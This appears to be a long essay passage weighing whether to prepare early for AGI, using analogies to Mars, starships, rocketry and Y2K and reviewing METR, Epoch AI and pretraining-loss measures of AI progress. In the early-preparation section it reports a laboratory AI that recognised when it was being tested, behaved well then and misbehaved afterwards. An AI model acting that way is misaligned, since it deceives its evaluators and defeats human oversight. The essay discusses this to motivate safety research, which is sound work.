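A better reference class would follow a rule written down before anyone looks at the results. One such rule would include every technology that well-funded groups were trying to build and that no known law of nature ruled out. The list would include the atomic bomb and the aeroplane, but also commercial fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s. It would exclude nuclear weapons as a prospect in 1400, because nobody was trying to build them then. People could still argue about which projects belong on the list, but they couldn't pick a single example because they liked its outcome.

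### Whether early preparation is worthless

Dionysus's claim about action could be true even if the comparison with gunpowder is poor. One of the effective altruist sceptics defends it with an example that doesn't involve weapons. Researchers who wanted to know how a completely new type of drug affects the mind, but couldn't make it, simulate it or test it on anyone, could think about it for a hundred years and learn almost nothing. A year of experiments would then teach them more.

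The same sceptic applies this to humanoid robots. They might concentrate power if their makers keep them for themselves, but not very much if they are cheap enough for anyone to own, like smartphones. Nobody knows which will happen or what to prepare for, so the sceptic guesses that six months of study once robots make up 1% of the economy would be much more useful than five years of study now.

That is a good argument for waiting when waiting is cheap. Its force depends on how much time there will be between the first useful experiments and the point when it is too late to act on them. Suppose that a year of late work is worth r years of early work, and that there are E years of early work and L years of late work. If the benefits simply add up, the early work contributes this share of the total:

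E / (E + r × L)

At the sceptic's ratio of a hundred to one, 20 years of early work contributes about 9% of the total if the late period lasts two years, but 44% if it lasts only three months. People who expect robots to spread gradually over decades can wait, but they may not have that long if AI speeds up its own development.

The example of the untested drug also assumes there is no data, while AI researchers can run experiments on existing models. Alexander therefore favours building small versions of later problems and trying to solve them now. One problem that worries researchers is a system that hides its faults from the people trying to fix them. He describes a laboratory AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the tests and misbehaved again afterwards. This was harmless in a simple program but would be dangerous in one that controlled weapons. Gunpowder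 does not change its behaviour when it is being tested. This difference makes early experiments on AI more valuable, since it may be easier to learn how a system deceives its testers while it is still bad at it.

The sceptic accepts that research on language models might be useful if they lead to AGI, but doubts that they will. According to the sceptic, MIRI expected AGI to come from programs that manipulate symbols until around 2016, when neural networks were already doing better. If AGI comes from something other than language models, some of today's experiments may be equally irrelevant. Other work, such as methods for detecting when a system behaves differently during testing, could apply to many kinds of AI.

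For problems too distant even for small experiments, Alexander recommends looking for cheap precautions, and gives the example of the Y2K bug. To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so a program calculating in 2000 the age of someone born in 1965 could get:

00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35

Programmers in 1970 could have predicted that storing years as two digits would cause trouble in 2000, even though they couldn't have predicted what computers would be like by then. If they had changed the format early, their successors would not have had to rewrite so much code against a deadline.

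Y2K is a limited guide to AGI by the standards of Hesse and Bartha, because everyone knew exactly when the year 2000 would begin and what would go wrong, while nobody knows either about AGI. The late repairs were very expensive but mostly worked, which is some support for waiting. Still, the example refutes the general claim that people cannot usefully prepare for a technology they cannot foresee.

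Even a committee worried in 1400 about gunpowder blowing up cities might have given useful advice without knowing anything about uranium. It could have recommended keeping large stores of gunpowder outside the walls, which would have remained useful advice for centuries. In 1654, for example, a store of about 30 tonnes exploded in Delft and destroyed a large part of the city.

Researchers also have to rule out some dangers before they do the experiment. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of superintelligence, recalls that physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and the heat might have made the reaction spread. The physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it, so the fire would go out. They needed good measurements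 from earlier, safer experiments as well as theory, and AI researchers have nothing as reliable as nuclear physics for a similar calculation.

Some work takes a long time however many people do it, such as training specialists, negotiating treaties or letting a new theory mature. One safety researcher wouldn't be surprised if 90% of the useful hours of work on AGI safety had to wait until AGI was almost here, but hopes that people can do much of the important conceptual work earlier because it needs time more than staff. On this view, early preparation is worth doing even if it is a small share of the total effort.

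Szilard's career is a test of what a person can achieve with an accurate early warning. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who examined whether he really had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. He predicted correctly that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that they could matter in the conflict with Germany. His precautions had mixed results:

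- In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. It isn't clear whether he wanted to keep the idea secret or bring it to the attention of the military, but the patent did neither. Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, asks a historian of nuclear secrecy how it could have helped, since patents usually make things more public.
- He persuaded other scientists to hold back many sensitive results. This largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, after which several countries started weapons programmes.
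- In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. The committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI has an interest in showing that early warnings work, which makes this modest conclusion more credible. Szilard had 12 years' notice and understood the mechanism, but still had little influence on the result. Secrecy was his most effective precaution, but it required every leading physicist in the field to cooperate, and it broke down when one refused.

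## Comparisons with interstellar travel and life on Mars

Physicists already have the science for a starship, whereas nobody in 1400 had the science for a nuclear weapon. No known law of nature forbids a slow voyage to another star, but it would be odd for a government to start drafting immigration rules for the planets there. Some people see AGI the same way, as possible in principle but too remote to be worth planning for. Their argument depends on AGI being far away and progress toward it being slow, and it can hold even if no basic science is missing.

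### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known comparison comes from Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group and in 2015 was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interviewer asked him whether computers might be sentient in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation systems had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people.

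He then said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, but he didn't think it was productive to work on that today. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years, and he worried more about machines displacing workers.

At a conference in March 2016, Ng repeated that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. This is a modest position about how he should spend his own time, and it is compatible with other people doing the work.

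The comparison is convincing about Mars because the problem would develop slowly and visibly. People would have to get there, build a colony and then fill it. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, so the colonists would have plenty of time to react. The conclusion applies to AI only if people will also have long notice of problems with AI, which is disputed.

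The computer scientist Stuart Russell has answered that current AI research is more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. That is a fair reply to a company whose stated goal is AGI, but it assumes that AGI is close to being built.

People also prepared very early for one Martian problem, contamination by microbes from Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and NASA baked its two Viking landers to kill microbes before launching them in 1975. Nobody can remove microbes from Mars once they have spread, so this precaution had to be taken in advance. Overpopulation can wait because the people living there could deal with it later.

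Ng now gives much shorter timescales. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that in February 2026 he said AGI, which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, was decades away. A month earlier, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he called AGI a term of hype and proposed a new version of the Turing test for it. He still dismisses warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng told Bloomberg TV in September that they were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry encourages them to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century at about one in 10 million.

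That estimate can no longer be justified by AGI being remote. If AGI has, say, an 80% chance of arriving this century, the estimate holds only if the chance that AGI then causes extinction within the century is at most about one in 8 million. Ng must therefore think that AGI would be extremely safe, and the comparison with overpopulation on Mars doesn't help show that.

### Faster than light, slower than light, and AI

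In 2021 a reader asked Scott Alexander why anyone should put the chance of AGI within 50 years at tens of percent instead of millionths of a percent. In his reply in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander started from even odds, which he called the stupidest possible starting point, and looked for reasons to change them. He gave faster-than-light travel by 2100 lower odds because it seems physically impossible. He did the same for good slower-than-light starships because space travel isn't advancing very fast and "nobody is really working on it that hard". He found no such reason to lower the odds for AI, which was advancing quickly and had very capable researchers with billions of dollars. If anything, he thought surveys and trend lines should raise them.

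Even odds are a poor starting point for dates, for the reasons that apply to Alexander's later rule about total uncertainty. But his reasons for moving away from them are useful, because they separate three things that "possible in principle" lumps together: whether physics allows a technology, how fast people are getting closer to it, and how hard they are trying. Here is how a crewed starship and AGI compare:

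| | Crewed starship | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mechanics and relativity | None of general intelligence |
| Distance to the goal | Millions of times more energy per kilogram than today's probes | Unknown |
| Working example | None | Human brains |
| Recent progress | No probe has left the Solar System faster than Voyager 1, launched in 1977 | Rapid gains on many tests |
| Money | Small research projects | Several of the world's richest companies |

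The energy gap is easy to calculate. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres per second. A ship that reached Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, within a working lifetime would need roughly a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres per second. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram would need:

(30,000 / 17)² ≈ 3.1 million times as much energy

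Physics also rules out reaching that speed with better versions of today's rockets. The rocket equation gives the mass at launch for each kilogram that reaches the final speed:

launch mass / final mass = e^(final speed / exhaust speed)

Chemical rockets expel their exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the exponent is about 6,700 and the answer has nearly 2,900 digits. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody can do a calculation like this for language models, so it is not known whether they are similarly limited.

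Interstellar travel is much easier with a lighter payload. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, aimed to use lasers to push sails weighing a few grams to 20% of the speed of light. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that the full output of China's Three Gorges Dam for 100 seconds would bring a 10-gram probe to 7.1% of the speed of light, but a one-kilogram probe to only 0.7%. So the date of the first starship depends on what counts as a starship, much as the date of AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

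Far more money is going into AI than into interstellar travel. Starshot began with a pledge of $100 million, and NASA's 2017 concept for a probe that would leave for Alpha Centauri in 2069 had no funding. Evans noted in May 2024 that Nvidia had sold $47.5 billion worth of chips in the previous 12 months and couldn't meet demand. The long history of fusion research shows that money doesn't guarantee success, but this level of spending means that one of Alexander's two reasons for doubting starships doesn't apply to AGI.

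The human brain is the best argument for treating AGI differently from interstellar travel and life on Mars. It runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence can't require impossible amounts of energy. But we can't predict from the brain's existence when AGI will be built. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone flew an aeroplane, and copying birds closely turned out to be the wrong method.

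### Starflight writers who expected AGI first

In 2011 Keith Wiley of the University of Washington argued that AGI would arrive decades to more than a century before engineers solved the problem of interstellar propulsion, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. He expected none of the propulsion methods under study to be ready before the second half of this century, if then. For AGI, he pointed out that researchers regularly reported progress and were willing to discuss dates, while no expert was predicting that anyone would soon start building starships. This evidence is weaker, because people can discuss dates for a technology that never arrives.

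Marc Millis, a propulsion physicist, forecast the arrival of starships by estimating when society would have enough energy to spare. Centauri Dreams' *Musings on Impartiality* (2011) gives his result as about two centuries, with huge uncertainty. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight in the News* (2012) adds that he thought a ship for about 500 people could be ready by around 2200, though it might be too slow to reach another star. Millis remarked that the rewards of starflight are so far off that nobody needs to skew the results towards near-term promises. Forecasters at AI companies do have that incentive, because their employers raise money on what AI will do soon.

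A starship may even need AGI. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach Proxima, so a probe that requested help from Earth would wait over eight years for a reply. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) describes a paper in which Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter consider probes that would form and test their own hypotheses and might set their own goals. They define AGI as AI that performs a broad range of mental tasks at least about as well as humans. Wilkins's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025) reports a much bolder claim by Demis Hassabis, who said that AGI would let people start colonising the galaxy in 2030. Even with very capable designers, the energy figures above make that date very hard to believe.

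If these writers are right about the order, AGI will arrive before starships, but it could still be a hundred years away.

### When to launch a starship

A crew that left for another star today might be overtaken by a faster ship that left later. This happens in A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", where the travellers arrive after 500 years to find the system full of people who set out after them. But a crew that always waits for a better ship never arrives. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) calculated the best time to leave.

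Let D be the distance, v₀ today's top speed and g the yearly rate at which speed grows. A crew that waits t years and then leaves will arrive after:

total time = t + D / (v₀ × e^(gt))

Waiting one more year adds a year to the first term and shortens the flight by a fraction g of its length. Waiting is worthwhile as long as that saving is more than a year, so the best moment to leave comes when the flight would take exactly 1/g years. The wait until then is:

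t = ln(g × D / v₀) / g

Proxima is 4.25 light years away, and at Voyager 1's speed the trip would take about 75,000 years. The formula gives these results for different growth rates:

| Yearly growth in speed | Wait | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,320 years | 1,000 years | 5,320 years |
| 0.7% | 895 years | 143 years | 1,038 years |
| 1.4% | 497 years | 71 years | 568 years |
| 5% | 165 years | 20 years | 185 years |

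Every row uses the same distance and starting speed. A launch today would be about 4,300 years too early in the first row and less than 200 years too early in the last.

Kennedy used a different star and a faster ship. According to Centauri Dreams, he considered a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, with speed starting at 150 kilometres per second and doubling every century. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives his result as a wait of about 635 years and a flight of 145, with growth of "about 1.4% per annum". Doubling every century is growth of about 0.7% a year, and the formula gives Kennedy's result at that rate. The 1.4% may refer to energy, which would grow twice as fast as speed. Heller treats it as growth in speed and gives Kennedy's total as 712 years instead of 780.

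Heller calculated a much higher growth rate in speed, 4.72% a year, by comparing a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with Voyager 1, which moves at 17,000 metres per second. At that rate, it isn't worth waiting for faster spacecraft once a trip would take less than about 22 years. He warns that small changes in the growth rate have dramatic effects on the predictions.

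A worked example by Appell (2020), in *Q: When should we launch a spaceship to another star system?*, supports this point. Appell recommends waiting 852 years and then flying for 144, assuming that speeds grow by about 0.7% a year. But the speeds he starts from, 27 metres per second in 1800 and 24,000 in 2010, imply growth of about 3.2%. Correcting this error cuts the wait by more than six centuries, to about 230 years, and the flight to 31 years.

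Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected to both ends of Heller's line. Horses were much faster than the first locomotive, and Voyager 1's speed should be dated to the 1970s, when NASA launched it. Ending the line in 1977 raises the growth rate to almost 6% a year but leaves decades of no growth afterwards. One reader suggested that each kind of transport follows its own S-shaped curve, and that chemical rockets are near the top of theirs.

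If growth has stopped, the formula implies that travelers should leave now. The trip would take 75,000 years, but no faster ship would ever overtake them. Waiting makes sense only while progress continues. Similarly, if AI stopped improving, people would have to keep using today's models, and there would be no reason to put off studying them.

Progress also depends on some people not waiting. One reader of Centauri Dreams compared this to buying computers. One buyer can save money by waiting for a faster machine, but if everyone waited, the sales that pay for faster machines would disappear. Kennedy assumed that growth would continue, and replied to readers that world growth is surprisingly resilient to catastrophe.

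The calculation is less favourable to waiting when the job is research, because a ship keeps the engine it left with, while researchers can change their tools as they go. Suppose that a study of AI safety would take ten years with today's tools, and that better tools double the speed of the work every year. A team that had to keep the tools it started with should wait 2.8 years and would finish after 4.2. A team that starts now and upgrades continuously finishes after:

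ln(1 + 10 × ln 2) / ln 2 ≈ 3.0 years

Starting early is the better choice in this example, although most of the work still happens near the end. The example assumes that the early work is on the right subject.

Someone who calls AGI too remote to plan for is therefore assuming slow growth, even if they don't mention a rate. Ng's attitude of 2015 is sensible if growth is slow, but it could leave people with no time to prepare if growth is fast. The argument depends more on whether measured AI abilities are speeding up or levelling off than on anything about Mars or Proxima.

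### Apollo, early aeroplanes and a badly aimed rocket

Three other writers compare building AGI to reaching the Moon instead of another star. All three think that an important theory is missing. Benedict Evans concludes that nobody can know how far away AGI is, Rodney Brooks that it is very far away, and Eliezer Yudkowsky that people might build it without knowing how to direct it.

In Evans's comparison, the Apollo engineers had a theory that developers of language models lack, and could even model what would happen if they made their rockets 25% bigger. Yet he grants that the models "do seem to be getting close" as developers make them bigger. His comparison also makes rocketry sound more predictable than it was. The engineers had a theory of gravity but still had to find out by experiment whether some designs worked. Violent pressure waves that nobody could fully predict kept occurring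 in the Saturn V's main engines, and engineers cured them largely by trial and error, which included setting off small bombs inside running engines.

Brooks, a roboticist, compares the AI of 2020 to the aeroplanes of 1910. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he expects the technology to transform war, trade and ordinary life, as aeroplanes did, and deep learning to look quaint and dangerous in retrospect. But he likens achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to a winged aircraft would make possible. He thinks it will take the equivalent of rockets, which work on different principles. In surveys, Brooks usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does.

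He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the problem is. The rocket equation shows how much this could matter. Reaching orbit from Earth takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to air and gravity. With an average exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, every tonne that reaches orbit needs about 10 tonnes on the launch pad. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the required speed doubles and the figure rises to about 110 tonnes. At four times the diameter, it is about 12,000 tonnes. People who had never measured gravity could not have known which of these figures applied to their planet.

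Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit, so the analogy isn't separate evidence for them. Wings can't reach the Moon because they need air, but Brooks doesn't say what human-level intelligence needs that deep learning can't supply. A reader also objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas people can build many useful things on the way from current AI to human-level AI, each of which could fund the next and teach people something about minds.

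The history of flight doesn't support a very long wait either. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew, and Robert Goddard launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. People were developing rockets while others improved aeroplanes, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 59 years after 1910. Adding 59 years to 2020 gives 2079, which is late but well within the range that AI researchers give in surveys.

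Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote "The Rocket Alignment Problem" in 2018 to explain a worry about control. The essay is a dialogue set in a world where people build powerful flying machines but have neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Most of them think that a craft bound for the Moon should simply point at it. A researcher replies that nobody knows which direction would work, and studies an easier question first, how fast a cannon must fire a ball so that it circles an airless planet forever. Her critic finds this useless, because nobody plans to go to the Moon by cannonball. But the question has an exact answer, where g is now the strength of gravity at the surface and R is the planet's radius:

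speed = √(g × R)

An object in a circular orbit just above Earth's surface would travel at about 7.9 kilometres per second. Anyone who can derive this speed understands why objects stay in orbit, and they could not gain that understanding just by adding thrust to a rocket.

The essay shows that making a machine more powerful and knowing where it will go are separate problems. It doesn't show that AI researchers are as ignorant as the people in the story, and one of its defenders has said it was only meant to make Yudkowsky's view concrete. It also doesn't address dates. In an online discussion, a critic suggested that engineers without a theory of gravity could still fit a rough curve to their results and correct their aim.

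Real engineers needed corrections even with Newton's laws. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September. The engineers could try again because the miss did no harm. Evans identifies this as the flaw in his own comparison, since a failure of the Apollo programme could not have ended humanity, even in theory.

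## Whether measured AI abilities are accelerating or levelling off

If the longest software task that AI can finish grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals, it is growing exponentially with a constant doubling time. Many people call this acceleration because each step adds more hours than the last. In the stricter sense, growth accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. A plateau means that growth slows as the quantity nears a ceiling.

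A plateau is hard to see coming, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In the standard S-curve, y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start:

growth rate = k × (1 − y / L)

Suppose a quantity follows an S-curve and starts by doubling every 3.6 months. At a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time is 4 months, and at half it is 7.2. Estimates of doubling times for AI are uncertain by about 20% either way, so a trend could come within two or three doublings of its ceiling before anyone could be sure it was slowing. Fitting an S-curve to the early data doesn't help because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

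### Airliners after the 1960s

Sceptics often cite airliners as an example of a technology that levelled off. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used them in a 2014 talk to argue that computing would do the same. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 950. If speeds had kept growing at the same percentage rate, airliners would have reached roughly 25,000 kilometres per hour by 2026, but they now cruise at about 900.

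Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people could afford a ticket. Airliners kept improving in other ways, and new ones burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s.

A long trend can stop before it reaches a physical limit because the next step costs more than people will pay. But engineers could name the cause of the plateau in speed, and a sceptic about AI should be able to name what would cause a plateau in AI abilities. The main candidates are a shortage of new text for pretraining and limits on how far developers can scale up reinforcement learning.

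### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success averages one half, but it can vary between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

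METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. Unlike most office work, the tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best model managed about an hour, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months.

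### How far to trust the hours

METR has changed its tasks twice since that first estimate. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent because of a change in METR's testing software. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

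Because the tasks changed, comparing old figures with new ones is unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. A rise from 12 hours then to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, as if progress had slowed. A rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. A fair comparison needs old and new models tested on the same tasks.

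The hour estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and few were long enough to test its limit. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Getting better data would take a lot of work, since timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. METR called measurements above 16 hours on the January tasks unreliable, which is a large part of why it needed harder ones.

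METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

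GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, a gap of about tenfold, or 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI's 80% horizon therefore reaches a given length about a year after its 50% horizon does. Extending the same curve to 99% gives Astra a horizon of about 19 seconds. That is hard to believe of a system that proves theorems, and it illustrates why METR doesn't report a 99% figure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

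### From 27 hours to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Getting there from 27 hours takes:

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

The table gives the wait under several assumptions, counting from November 2026. The rows for 80% success use Astra's ratio between the two horizons.

| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months, 50% success | 22 months | September 2028 |
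| Doubling every 7 months, 50% success | 43 months | June 2030 |
| Doubling time starts at 3.6 months and shrinks by a tenth with each doubling, 50% success | 17 months | April 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, 80% success | 34 months | September 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months, 80% success | 67 months | June 2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours | Never | Never |

If the starting point is off by a factor of 2.3, the first date moves by only about four months. The growth rate and whether growth continues matter much more. The trend in the row with a shrinking doubling time can't continue for long, because infinitely many doublings would fit into the first three years. The last row would be hard to rule out today, because at 27 hours, a tenth of 270 hours, the slowdown would be within the margin of error.

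Nobody has timed people on year-long tasks with checkable answers, so all of these dates extrapolate far beyond any measurement. A year-long task is also different from 2,000 one-hour tasks, because METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, such as fixing a complicated system where each repair reveals a new fault. A model that reached 2,000 hours would be extremely useful for software, but it would not be an AGI under definitions that require learning or physical work.

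### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single index. It found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The two trend lines are nearly 5 points apart at the changeover, so reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth.

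Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. The trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra had also been above the line in September, with a score of 169, and its successor roughly tied with Fable. These results suggest that progress has sped up again, but a few high scores in one autumn are not enough to establish a new rate.

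METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace also suggests acceleration. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The low end would be a modest speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

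The earlier speed-up is better established. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its own index, where the rate of improvement rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons, where the rate rose by 40%. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that three had sped up with reasoning models. All three mainly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth did not speed up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. Progress may therefore have accelerated much less on work that is hard to score.

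### Why the choice of scale matters

The exponential growth in time horizons and the straight-line rise in the index could reflect the same progress. If every 4.2-point rise in the index corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 3.6 months.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a measurement problem affects every claim about the speed of AI progress. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability. Suppose a model starts with a score of 50% on a test, and its odds of answering a question correctly triple every year. Its yearly scores would be 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. On a graph, the scores would level off, the odds would rise ever more steeply, and the logarithm of the odds would rise in a straight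 line.

Lewis accepts that measurements can still rank models, so AI can fairly be said to be improving. Judging whether that improvement is accelerating requires units that matter for some purpose. Hours of skilled work are a sensible unit for a company deciding what to delegate. But if the question is whether AI can replace a research team, another doubling in those hours might make no difference or a decisive one.

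### Mathematical problems

The number of open mathematics problems resolved is a measure of progress that doesn't depend on a benchmark. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in a single year was four. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems, on 20 November.

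This is very strong evidence of what AI can now do, but weaker evidence of how fast it is improving. If many of the problems required about the same level of ability, a steadily improving system would solve none of them for years and then dozens in a few months. The count will also level off whatever happens to AI, because at the same pace the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

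A larger set of attempts gives a better idea of how much remains unsolved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in October after posing about 4,000 open problems to a model. Of the 372, 63% were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried, and most of the others were proofs of special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, developers can get more results by trying more problems, even if the model doesn't improve.

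### What pretraining loss adds

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a figure that companies usually keep secret, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post proposes that companies use the loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on how fast they advance. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the third model.

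Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

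The evidence for the break in the trend comes from 13 models and one dataset, which OpenAI took from its own code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

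Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and gave this as one of loss's main weaknesses as a basis for limits. In the clearest example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, mostly because OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The gap is nearly as large on Epoch AI's public index, where they scored 129 and 147.

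A model with a lower loss than another can still get a lower score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit", 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. AI may therefore still be improving when the loss curve is flat, and a steep curve doesn't show how much more a model can do.

### The plateau claims of 2025

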